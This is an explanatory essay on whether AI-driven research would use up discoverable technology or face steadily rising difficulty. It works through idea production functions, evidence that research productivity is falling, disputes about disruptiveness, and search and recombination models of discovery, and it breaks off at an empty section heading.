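# Will AI-accelerated research exhaust discoverable technology or meet steadily rising difficulty?

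## What would it mean for discoverable technology to run out?

For nearly all of history, the amount of research has depended on how many people were free to do it. Economists who study long-run growth treat discovery as production, with researchers as the input and better technology as the output. If AI systems could do the work of scientists and engineers, the amount of research would no longer depend on the number of people. Some people expect that discovery would then quickly find all the useful technology that physics allows and level off. Others expect each advance to take more research than the last, so that even a huge research workforce would make slow progress.

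Discoverable technology could "run out" in two senses. There could be nothing left to discover, as when someone reaches the last item on a list. Or discoveries could keep getting harder, as in an oil field where each barrel costs more to pump than the one before and the owners usually give up with some oil still in the ground. The reality could also be a mixture, and people easily take evidence for one as evidence for the other.

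### Measuring how hard discovery is

Research effort is the total human and AI work put into discovery, measured in equivalent human researchers. An AI system that does the work of fifty scientists adds fifty to the total. Research productivity is the proportional rate of technological improvement divided by the research effort that produced it. Suppose a thousand engineers improve a battery by 10% a year, and a decade later the same 10% takes two thousand. Research productivity has halved, although the battery is still improving at the same rate. Similarly, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reported that doubling the density of computer chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

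Economists put these quantities together in an idea production function, a formula that gives the rate of new discoveries from research effort and the level of technology already reached. The version in common use goes back to work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of fitting it to data. With L for research effort, it reads:

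growth rate of A = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. It can stand for something as narrow as the density of a chip or as broad as the productivity of an economy. The left-hand side is a percentage rate, so 0.05 means that technology improves by 5% a year. The constant θ (theta) sets the scale and depends on the units of A and L.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the stepping-on-toes effect, in which doubling the research effort at one time yields less than double the discoveries because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1, there is no such loss. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times as many researchers.

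The exponent β (beta) measures the strength of the fishing-out effect, in which progress gets harder because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that a given research staff can achieve. If β is 0, progress gets no harder, and a fixed staff could sustain exponential growth forever.

"Harder" here refers to percentage gains. If β is 0.5, a team of constant size improves technology at a percentage rate about 29% lower each time technology doubles. But that smaller percentage applies to a base twice as large, so the team's absolute improvement per year rises by about 41%. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, shows that the formula can also be written for absolute gains, with 1 − β as the exponent on A. In that form, past discoveries help researchers whenever β is below 1, even while percentage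 gains get harder.

Dividing both sides of the formula by L gives research productivity, which can fall for two separate reasons. If β is above zero, it falls as technology advances. If λ is below 1, it also falls when more people work at the same time. A field with declining research productivity may therefore have used up its easier discoveries, or it may just have too many people working at once.

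The returns to research effort, r, is the exponent λ divided by the exponent β. It is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Erdil and colleagues note that once technology and effort are both growing exponentially, r is also the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. If r is 0.5, research effort that grows by 4% a year supports technology that grows by 2% a year.

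Under this formula, ideas can keep getting harder to find without ever running out. As long as research effort grows exponentially, so does technology, for any positive β. A larger β only slows progress. Even if research effort stopped growing, technology would keep improving. With β at 1, for example, each doubling would then take twice as long as the one before.

### Ceilings

So the formula does not include a ceiling, meaning a level of performance that no amount of research can exceed. Anyone who believes there is one has to add it to the formula. Thermodynamics, for example, limits the fraction of heat that any engine running between two given temperatures can turn into work. Saturation is the slowing of discovery as a field nears its ceiling or runs out of useful things to find.

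A field can saturate while the service it contributes to keeps improving. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all helped lower the price of light. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include that price among their cases but gave up because they did not know how to add up all the research behind it. A study of fluorescent bulbs alone would at some point have found little room for improvement, even though the price of light was still falling.

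Technological maturity is saturation on the largest scale, a state in which a civilisation has attained nearly all the capability that physics permits. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argues that neglecting some directions of research would only delay this, since better instruments and understanding would in time make them easy.

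Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could fail. Some technology might be physically possible but so difficult to develop that it stays out of reach however long people try. Or people might never develop something they could have developed. In either case, research would stop short of what physics allows. Even if the conjecture is true, "eventually" could mean fifty years or fifty thousand.

### Twenty steps

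There are three separate claims here: that useful discoveries are finite, that each one takes more resources than the last, and that discovery will soon stop. The third does not follow from the first two, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that exactly twenty steps of technological improvement are possible. The first takes one unit of research effort, and each later step takes twice as much as the one before. The twentieth takes 524,288 units, and all twenty together take 1,048,575. In this example, the number of discoveries is finite and each takes more effort than the last.

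Research effort begins at one unit a year. If it grows by 5% a year, researchers complete the twentieth step after about 223 years. If it quadruples every year, they complete it in the eleventh year. Difficulty rises identically in both cases, and research productivity falls by the same factor of 524,288 between the first step and the last.

Rising difficulty delays slow-growing effort far more than fast-growing effort. If every step had required one unit of effort, effort growing at 5% a year would have finished the list in about 14 years, and effort quadrupling each year would have finished it in the third year. With the required effort doubling at each step, they took 223 years and 11 years.

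A finite list of steps may never be finished in practice. If effort grew by 5% a year for a century and then stayed constant at about 125 units a year, researchers would complete eleven steps in that first century. The remaining nine would take more than 8,000 years, about half of it spent on the last step. That step would be physically possible, but hardly anyone would plan around reaching it.

Effort cannot quadruple forever, so the argument about AI also needs a case in which its growth slows. Suppose effort quadruples each year until the sixth year and then goes back to growing at 5%. The table compares this case with the two simpler ones and also shows what would happen if the list held thirty steps.

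| Growth of research effort | Years to step 10 | Years to step 20 | Years to step 30, if it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | about 81 | about 223 | about 365 |
| Quadruples every year | about 6 | about 11 | about 16 |
| Quadruples until year 6, then 5% a year | about 6 | about 86 | about 228 |

The example is also a case of the idea production function. If each step doubles performance and costs twice as much as the previous one, then λ = 1 and β = 1, with a ceiling added at roughly a million times the starting level.

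The slow growth rate is realistic, since MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They project that once AI research effort matches that of all human researchers, it would grow about fivefold a year over the following decade in their conservative scenario and 25-fold in their aggressive one. Quadrupling every year is therefore slightly below their range. These projections extrapolate from trends in computing hardware and software efficiency, and they count only thinking, a limitation the paper discusses. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that the feedback from AI improving AI is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself.

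### What an observer would see

On the slow path, steps soon come about every 14 years. A scientist would see two or three in a career, while the research workforce quadrupled. Discovery would clearly be continuing and getting harder, but nobody could tell from the effort each step took whether the list held twenty steps or two hundred, because the fifteenth step would take the same effort either way.

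On the fast path, researchers complete two steps a year for about a decade, and then no more. In the year after the last step, they would put in more than four million units of effort and find nothing. Real fields would probably slow down before they stopped, so an observer who knew what to measure could get some warning. Each doubling of cumulative effort produces the same number of doublings in technology, r, while a field is far below a ceiling, and fewer each time as it gets close. The observer could therefore detect the ceiling from a fall in r, but not from falling research productivity, which occurs on every path from the first step onward.

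The path with a six-year burst is the most likely to mislead observers. By the tenth year, progress has slowed from two steps a year to about one every three years, and it is still slowing. Eight of the twenty steps would remain, and researchers would need about 75 more years to complete them, but technology would seem to have run out.

Testing and adoption can also slow progress. A drug trial takes a certain amount of time no matter how many researchers are waiting for its results. A slow input like this, which limits output however abundant the other inputs become, is called a bottleneck. Suppose every step took at least a year. The slow path would not change, because each of its steps already takes at least that long. The quadrupling path would take twenty years instead of eleven, even though the number of steps and the research each one needs would stay the same.

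### Why the difference matters

How fast research effort grows largely determines how long a period of rapid change would last, and therefore how much time people would have to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological and political events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Human deliberation, elections, courts and treaty negotiations would not have sped up to match. If the same inventions were spread over two centuries, each generation would have time to adapt to a few of them before the next arrived.

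How powerful the technology would be at the end depends much more on the number of steps than on the speed of the search. If each step doubles performance, twenty steps multiply it about a million times and thirty multiply it about a billion times. On the quadrupling path, the ten extra steps take only five more years. A forecaster who expected twenty steps when there were thirty could therefore be roughly right about how long a fast transition would last, but would be wrong about the final performance by a factor of about a thousand. On the slow path, the same mistake would shift the date of the last discovery by 142 years, and nobody alive at the start would live to see the difference.

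## How much harder has research become so far?

The United States has had to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep productivity growing at a steady rate. This estimate comes from Bloom and colleagues, who applied the same method to computer chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the US economy as a whole. In nearly every case, research effort rose steeply while the rate of improvement held steady or fell.

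### Measuring effort and output

Nobody has a count of the scientists who have worked on corn since 1969, so the four economists began with spending on research. They divided it by the average income of male university graduates, which gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. If they had corrected only for inflation, a laboratory with a constant staff would have seemed to grow each year, because researchers' pay rises with the rest of the economy. Dividing by pay also gives less weight to less talented researchers, to the extent that they earn less, so the decline does not simply come from laboratories hiring weaker people as they expand.

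The economists mostly measured research output as a percentage rate of improvement. For the whole economy, they used the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines do not account for. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose by a factor of 23 and productivity growth fell by a little less than half, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Effort doubled about every 16 years, which was too slow to hold growth steady.

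Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better seeds grew much faster, by a factor of 23 for corn and six for wheat between 1969 and 2009. The increases are smaller if research on pests and weeds is included, and by that broader measure the research productivity of cotton even rose.

In medicine, the economists measured output as years of life saved and effort as the number of scientific publications on a disease. Between 1975 and 2006, publications of clinical trials on cancer rose 14-fold, and the years of life saved per trial fell by a factor of 4.8. For heart disease, years of life saved per trial fell by a factor of 25 between 1968 and 2011. Counting all publications instead of only trials lowers the cancer factor from 4.8 to 1.2, so the result depends heavily on how effort is measured. Cancer research became more productive until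 the mid-1980s, but then the gain from each published trial fell from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people to just over one. New drug approvals per unit of research effort also fell by a factor of five between 1970 and 2014.

The company data cover a wider range of industries but are less precise. Among 469 publicly traded companies with data spanning three decades, research effort nearly quadrupled, and sales growth per unit of effort fell by a factor of nine. Sales growth per unit of effort rose at about 12% of the companies.

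The table lists the results for which the economists estimated β, the strength of the fishing-out effect. The figures come from the 2017 version of the study, and the crop rows count only seed research.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
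| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 |
| Company sales | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 |

### The chip calculation

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. With continuous compounding, that is a growth rate of 35% a year. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort of some forty chip firms and equipment makers grew 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year. Since density kept growing at the same rate, research productivity fell by the same factor of 18, halving about every ten years. To get β, the economists divided the rate at which research productivity fell by the rate at which the technology improved:

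β = 6.8% ÷ 35% ≈ 0.2

In those 43 years, density doubled about 21 times, a roughly three-million-fold increase. Each doubling raised the research effort needed for the next by only about 14%.

The factor of 18 depends on whose research is included. The narrowest count across the industry gives 8. Counting only Intel and AMD gives 352, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so 352 mostly reflects the growth of two companies. The calculation also assumes that λ is 1, so it ignores crowding. If λ were 0.75, β would be about 0.15. The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, would still be about 5, so it is the safer number to use in a forecast.

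### Why β differs so much between fields

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, but β, which measures how much harder research gets per unit of progress, is 17 times smaller for chips because they made far more progress. One doubling of chip density raised the effort needed for the next doubling by 14%. By the same calculation, doubling the productivity of the US economy raises the effort needed for the next doubling about elevenfold, and doubling corn yields raises it almost 150-fold. Bloom and colleagues think chip research became so much less productive per person because people wanted better chips enough to keep paying for more research.

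Part of the spread in β comes from the choice of units. If engineers had counted the transistors along one edge of a chip instead of those on its whole surface, the gain over 43 years would have been about 1,700-fold instead of three-million-fold, and β would have been 0.4 instead of 0.2 for the same research. A high β for corn therefore does not show that corn is closer to a ceiling than chips are.

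Other choices also affect the estimates of β. When the economists also counted research on crop protection, β for corn fell to 4.5 and β for cotton turned negative. With two alternative series for researchers' pay, the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) puts β for the whole economy at 2.5 and 2.6, and β for chips still at 0.2. β is reliably higher for the economy than for chips, but the exact values are uncertain.

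### Is exponential growth a fair standard?

An essay reviewing the debate for the OECD found considerable agreement that, measured this way, constant research effort does not produce constant percentage gains. People disagree about whether that is a concern. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the study, asked why steady exponential growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for the study might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

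Some readers draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, that ideas are surprisingly easy to find. They would have expected each tenfold increase in effort to add only a fixed amount of progress, so that exponentially growing effort produced linear progress. Instead, progress has been exponential.

The argument that research has not become harder in absolute terms is good for chips. Density rose three-million-fold and effort 18-fold, so a year of one researcher's work added about 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip in 2014 as in 1971. The argument is much weaker for the whole economy. Productivity roughly tripled while the percentage gain per researcher fell by a factor of 41, so the absolute gain per researcher fell by a factor of about 14. Crops, like the economy, have a β above 1, which means that the absolute gain per researcher falls as technology improves. Life expectancy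 in the United States has followed the straight line that pessimists expect, rising by about 1.8 years a decade since 1950 while medical research grew exponentially.

None of this shows whether a ceiling is near. The economists wrote in *Great Ideas Are Getting Harder to Find* (MIT Sloan Management Review) of "encouraging signs" that new concepts had not run out, only become more expensive to find. But their study fits a single β to each field's whole history, so it could not have detected the late fall in r that marks a ceiling.

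### Scarcer ideas or scarcer growth?

The results for companies and for the whole economy relate research spending directly to economic growth, but many things can weaken the link between the two. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked patents, their measure of ideas, to US Census records on private employers from 1977 to 2021. They first examined whether research spending still produces patents, and then whether patents are still associated with growth.

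On the first step, they found no general decline. Patents per dollar of research had fallen among publicly traded companies, as earlier studies also reported, but had risen across all firms. Two measures that account for quality had also risen across all firms. These were citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Patents also became more responsive to spending. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20% more patents, and by the 2010s about 39% more.

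The second link also held up. In the first five-year period, a firm whose stock of patents grew ten percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–2017, the difference was 3.7 points. The part of growth that patents did not predict weakened. After the early 2000s, slow hiring and conditions common to all firms pulled sales growth down. Fort and colleagues suggest that ideas may be spreading less easily between firms, perhaps because large firms have become better at shutting out competitors.

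But patent counts are poorly suited to settling this dispute. A firm with 1,000 patents needs 50 new ones to increase its stock by 5%, and a firm with 2,000 needs 100. A research dollar can produce more patents than before and still add a smaller percentage to the stock. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their results predict more patents from more research, but not necessarily a faster-growing stock. In their breakdown, patents account for one to four percentage points of sales growth in each five-year period, with no upward trend, even though research spending tripled. That looks much like what Bloom and colleagues found. However, the total stock of US patents grew faster over the period, which is hard to reconcile with ideas steadily running out.

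Fort and colleagues also object to how Bloom and colleagues infer β. If every field and period can have its own value, the formula will fit any history. The criticism is fair, and it is a reason to be cautious about projecting a β of 3.4 into a world with very different researchers.

Their challenge most weakens the figures for companies and the whole economy, because regulation or market power could slow growth without research becoming any harder. It hardly affects the chip result, which is based on transistor counts that do not depend on how well the economy uses the transistors.

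Competition is another possible explanation for the rise in research effort. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, studied US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and found that research had a growing effect on a firm's productivity. They concluded that past research must also be losing value faster, as rivals overtake it. Bloom and colleagues also mention that established firms may be doing more "defensive" research to protect their positions. If so, part of the added effort went into keeping up with competitors, and AI researchers employed by rival firms would face the same competition.

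### Less disruptive papers and patents

A separate dispute concerns the kind of ideas researchers produce. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology were becoming less disruptive, meaning that new work increasingly built on earlier approaches rather than making them obsolete. They studied 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010.

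They measured this with an index based on citations. It covers all the later works that cite either a given paper or the sources in that paper's reference list:

CD index = (works citing only the paper − works citing both the paper and its sources) ÷ all works counted

Suppose ten later works cite a paper, its sources, or both. Three cite only the paper, five cite both, and two cite only the sources. The index is (3 − 5) ÷ 10, or −0.2. If all ten cited only the paper, the index would be 1.

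Incomplete records distort this index. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later work can be counted as citing its sources, so the paper scores a perfect 1 as soon as anyone cites it. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst and colleagues found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a perfect score that the original study's charts had left out. Works with no listed references become rarer over time, so the average score falls even if research has not changed. When Holst and colleagues corrected the original simulations, even random citation reproduced the decline.

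Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). Using the critics' data, index and statistical model, they still found a significant decline in disruptiveness, about as large as the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize. Other critics remain unconvinced. *Below the Surface* (2026), a broader discussion of the health of science, cites five papers that dispute the finding and notes that the size of the decline is especially contentious.

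*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, a large majority of which reported a decline in disruptiveness. The original paper's three authors all worked on this inventory, so it is not a neutral assessment, but several of the studies do not use citations. One analysed the wording of US patents and found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Another found a decline among car models. There are exceptions, including papers on AI, which became more disruptive after 2014.

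So there probably was some decline, though its size is uncertain. This doesn't mean researchers are making fewer big discoveries. One study in the inventory found that the share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. A growing number of researchers produced a steady number of these papers, much as a growing number of engineers kept chips improving at a steady rate.

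The inventory also reports declining disruptiveness in Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints. Musicians do not have a fixed stock of natural facts to use up, so if disruptiveness falls in music too, the cause may have more to do with how traditions mature than with what remains to be discovered. Even if Park and colleagues are entirely right about the citations, their result is fairly weak evidence that discoverable technology is running out.

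### The burden of knowledge

Each new generation of researchers has to learn what is already known in a field before adding to it. The economist Benjamin Jones (not to be confused with Charles Jones) called this the burden of knowledge. In 2009 he documented that inventors were getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams. In his account, as a field grows, newcomers can study for longer, or specialize in a narrower part of it and rely on colleagues for the rest. As Fort and colleagues point out, Jones used a model to connect these trends to economic growth and did not measure the connection directly.

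This burden would be much smaller for an AI system. Training it takes time and money, but every copy then starts with the same knowledge, and one system can cover fields that no person could learn in a lifetime. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, expect that AI could make existing knowledge easier to navigate and let small teams do work that used to need large ones. They review evidence that researchers publish more with AI assistance, without a matching gain in novelty or disruption. That evidence is mostly about people using AI as a tool, so little of it applies to AI systems that do the research themselves.

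The burden adds to the measured decline through the hours that researchers spend reading, meeting and explaining things to one another. Longer schooling explains less of the decline than one might think, because Bloom and colleagues start from research spending, which leaves out most of the years a future engineer spends at school and university. Larger teams do not necessarily lower research productivity either. Three specialists who finish a project in a third of the time have used no more effort than one generalist.

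If those hours took up half of everyone's time, research productivity would be half what it could be. To explain the whole 18-fold decline in chips, they would have had to grow from nothing to more than 94% of the working day, which seems implausible. But specialists may also miss connections a generalist would have seen, and counting hours would not capture that loss.

### Human limits and the subject matter

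Crowding may also explain part of the decline. If λ were 0.5 in chip research, crowding would account for a factor of about four in the 18-fold decline, leaving a factor of about four for the fishing-out effect. It is unclear whether AI would reduce crowding, because thousands of copies of one model might coordinate well or might all try the same idea first.

Some of the difficulty clearly comes from the subject being studied. In his newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, the economist Matt Clancy notes that a corn plant in Iowa produced about as much grain in 2020 as one did in 1963. Yields per acre more than doubled because farmers planted more than twice as many plants on each acre. Faster reading by researchers would not have changed the yield of each plant. Theories of search address why progress can be so difficult in some directions. Bloom and colleagues do not estimate how much each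 cause contributed to the decline in research productivity. Their VoxEU article, *Ideas aren't running out, they are getting more expensive to find*, describes the reasons as harder to understand than the decline itself.

The division matters because human limits could affect research in two ways. If reading and coordination take up a constant share of researchers' time, AI would raise research productivity once by removing that burden, and productivity would then go on falling as before. If that share has been growing as knowledge accumulates, its growth accounts for part of the β that economists measure, and β would be lower for AI researchers.

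If limits of this second kind account for half of β in the whole economy, which is a generous assumption, removing them would lower β from 3.4 to 1.7. With λ at 1, each doubling of cumulative research effort would then produce roughly 0.6 doublings of productivity, up from 0.3. Raising productivity tenfold would take about 50 times the cumulative effort instead of about 2,500 times. Research would be far easier for AI than it has been for people, but it would still get harder as it progressed.

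## Why do new ideas get harder to find, and does the reason imply a ceiling?

Discovery would probably get harder even for researchers with no human limits, because each improvement has to beat everything that came before it. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) models technological progress on this idea. In the model, researchers draw candidate techniques at random and use the best one they have found so far. The better that technique is, the more candidates they have to draw to find a better one.

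### How often researchers beat the record

After N draws, each candidate is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one set a new record is 1/N. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, added up these chances to get the expected number of records, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N, which is close to the natural logarithm of N plus 0.58. Researchers can expect about 7.5 records in the first thousand draws and 14.4 in the first million, so the extra 999,000 draws produce only about seven more.

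*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) proves that the chance of beating the record falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of candidates tried. This holds for any continuous distribution of quality, with or without a ceiling. So when successes become rarer, researchers can infer that they have already searched a lot, but not whether they are near a ceiling.

### How much each record adds

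The size of the improvements depends on the upper tail of the distribution, which determines how quickly candidates become rarer as the standard rises. Jones's theorem gives a simple way to work this out, because after N draws the record is usually near the level that a single new draw has a 1/N chance of beating.

In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a candidate exceeds a quality x is x^(−α), where a larger α means a thinner tail. If α is 2, doubling the standard cuts the chance to a quarter. Setting this chance equal to 1/N gives a record of N^(1/α) after N draws. With α still at 2, going from a thousand draws to a million raises the record about 32-fold, from about 32 to 1,000.

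In an exponential distribution, each additional unit of quality divides the chance of a draw that good by the same factor. If that factor is e (about 2.7), the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), and the record after N draws is about ln N, the natural logarithm of N. Increasing the number of draws from a thousand to a million therefore only doubles the record, from 6.9 to 13.8.

In a uniform distribution, an idea's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and no idea can exceed 1. After N ideas, the record is about 1/N below that ceiling. Going from a thousand ideas to a million therefore raises the record from about 0.999 to 0.999999, a gain of about 0.1%.

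Researchers beat the record about seven times in each case. With the Pareto tail, each new record is typically about 1.65 times the last. With the exponential tail, it adds about one unit. With the uniform distribution, it divides the gap to the maximum by about 2.7.

The table adds three other distributions. The normal distribution is the bell curve. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve, which makes very good candidates more common than in a normal distribution. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model lifespans, has a thinner tail than the normal distribution.

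| Distribution of quality | Record after 1,000 draws | After 1 million | After 1 billion | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 2 | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 | none |
| Lognormal | 22 | 116 | 403 | none |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 | none |
| Normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 | none |
| Gompertz | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | none |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999 | 1 |

In the Gompertz case, enough draws would eventually exceed any level, but progress is so slow that people might well think they had reached a ceiling.

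### From tails to β

If each unit of research effort pays for one draw, N is cumulative research effort. With a Pareto tail, the model then leads exactly to the idea production function, with λ equal to 1 and β equal to α:

growth rate of A = (1/α) · L · A^(−α)

The fishing-out effect is therefore stronger when the tail is thinner. On this reading, the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for chips implies a very thick tail, where doubling the standard makes success only 13% less likely. Their published β for the US economy, 3.1 (3.4 in the 2017 version), implies that doubling the standard makes success about 8.6 times less likely.

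With an exponential tail, β rises as technology advances, and r, the returns to research effort, is about 1/ln N after N draws. It falls from 0.14 after a thousand draws to 0.07 after a million. In the earlier example of twenty steps, a falling r was a sign of an approaching ceiling, but here r falls even though there is no ceiling. A falling r is therefore good evidence of a ceiling only if there is some other reason to think the tail is Pareto.

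Whether progress has a ceiling also depends on the units used to measure it. Suppose the uniform distribution describes the share of occasions on which a machine part works. Going from 99.9% to 99.9999% is a gain of only about 0.1 percentage points, but the part now fails a thousand times less often. If progress is measured by the number of uses between failures, the distribution has a Pareto tail with α equal to 1 and no ceiling. The last 0.1 points are worth very little for a light bulb, but for an aircraft engine they could be worth more than all the earlier progress.

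### Why Kortum chose the Pareto tail

Kortum built a model to explain why US research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. In the model, researchers draw ideas at random, and an idea earns a patent if it is better than every earlier idea for the same type of product. When research effort doubles, researchers draw twice as many ideas a year. But once the total number of past draws has also doubled, each new idea is half as likely to earn a patent, so the number of patents a year returns to its earlier level.

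This part of the argument works with any continuous distribution. To get constant productivity growth from a constant number of patents, Kortum also needed the average patent to bring the same percentage improvement however advanced the technology was. He showed that only the Pareto distribution has this property. He therefore chose the Pareto tail to fit the growth record rather than observing it in a sample of ideas.

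In the model, progress could also stop without a ceiling. Each improvement takes more draws than the last, and firms keep paying for them because a growing economy makes each patent more valuable. Kortum notes that if the population and its skills stopped growing, the economy would reach a point where nobody chose to do research and productivity stopped rising. Better techniques would still exist, but finding them would cost more than they were worth. AI researchers that lowered the cost of a draw would postpone that point.

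### Combining old ideas into new ones

In Kortum's model, researchers draw from distributions that never change, and their successes do not help them make other discoveries. But real inventions become parts of later ones. Thomas Edison tried thousands of filament materials for his light bulb, and once it worked, other people could build desk lamps and headlights. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) modeled all new ideas as combinations of existing ones.

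The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the arithmetic of combining ideas. A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, researchers who test them all gain 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which yield about 61 more. Growth is unremarkable for several rounds, but there are 1.6 million untested pairs by the fifth round and 153 million by the sixth. If each test costs $1 million, the entire US economy of 2020 could have paid for about 21 million tests.

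From then on, the number of possible ideas no longer matters, because people lack the resources to examine most of them. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited more by the ability to process potential ideas into usable form than by the ability to generate them. In his model, if the useful share of pairs stays constant, an economy that spends a fixed share of its income on research settles into steady exponential growth. If combining ideas gets harder as they become more complicated, growth can slow or even halt. If combining gets easier, growth can accelerate without limit. The mathematics of combinations doesn't make any of these outcomes more likely than the others.

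Counting ideas as useful or useless also leaves out how good they are. A light bulb is valuable mostly because it is better than a candle, and only slightly because it adds a second source of light. Jones therefore combined Weitzman's model of recombining ideas with Kortum's model of searching for the best one. He was uneasy about having to assume a Pareto tail, since economists usually explain how Pareto distributions arise in other settings, such as city sizes.

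In Jones's model, an idea is a recipe, and each ingredient is either in it or not. Ten ingredients allow 2^10 recipes, or about a thousand, and twenty allow about a million. If the quality of each recipe is a draw from the exponential distribution described above, the best recipe has a quality of about 6.9 with ten ingredients and 13.9 with twenty. Doubling the number of ingredients doubles the best quality because the best quality grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes, which grows exponentially with the number of ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows by 4% a year, so does the quality of the best recipe.

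How fast technology improves depends on the tail of the distribution of recipe quality. Jones shows that exponential and normal tails both give steady growth, though it is half as fast with the normal tail. With a lognormal tail, growth accelerates, and with a Gompertz tail the best recipe improves by only a constant amount each year. If quality has a ceiling, recombining ingredients does not remove it. When quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best recipe from ten ingredients already reaches about 0.999, and the best from twenty reaches 0.999999, so the rapid growth in the number of recipes only makes the field saturate sooner.

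Growth in Jones's model still depends on research effort. Researchers have to add ingredients and evaluate the new recipes those ingredients make possible, so in the long run the number of ingredients grows steadily only if the number of researchers does. The model yields an economy-wide idea production function with a constant β, as Kortum's does.

### Recombination in medicines

Patented anti-allergic drugs provide some direct evidence on recombination. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, broke them down into functional groups, the small chemical structures that give a molecule its properties. Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of new drugs were new combinations of groups that earlier drugs had used, and 13% introduced a new group. The share with new groups had been falling.

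Researchers working on anti-allergic drugs were finding fewer new ingredients but still producing new drugs. Teng fitted a growth model to the data, and when he switched off recombination, growth fell by 80% in the short run and eventually to zero. The eventual fall to zero is a property of the model, and anti-allergic drugs are a small area of medicine with fairly simple molecules. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, a shortage of new ingredients would be weak evidence that useful products were about to run out.

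### Who checks all the recipes?

Jones's result requires someone to find the best of an enormous number of recipes. With 266 ingredients, there are about 10^80 recipes, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The US patent office divides technology into more than 150,000 detailed categories.

Jones replies that researchers can dismiss most combinations at once, as they would the "chicken ice cream" that the economist George Akerlof once joked about. He adds that chess grandmasters often find the best move after examining only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. And in the simplest version of the model, the number of recipes that beat the record grows in proportion to the number of researchers, so each researcher has a constant number of serious ideas to work on.

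Sorting through recipes takes almost no resources in the model. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that progress would slow down if examining each recipe took resources. Suppose the total number of recipes that researchers have tested grows by 4% a year. With the exponential tail, doubling the record means going from a thousand tested recipes to a million, which takes about 176 years. The next doubling requires a trillion recipes and takes another 352 years. If sorting takes no resources and the number of ingredients grows by 4% a year, each doubling of the record takes about 18 years.

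Much of the disagreement about recombination is therefore about whether the ability to recognise promising combinations can keep up with their number. People seem to have kept up so far, though nobody knows quite how. AI could extend that ability, and economists have begun to model how it might do so.

### Ranking candidates before testing them

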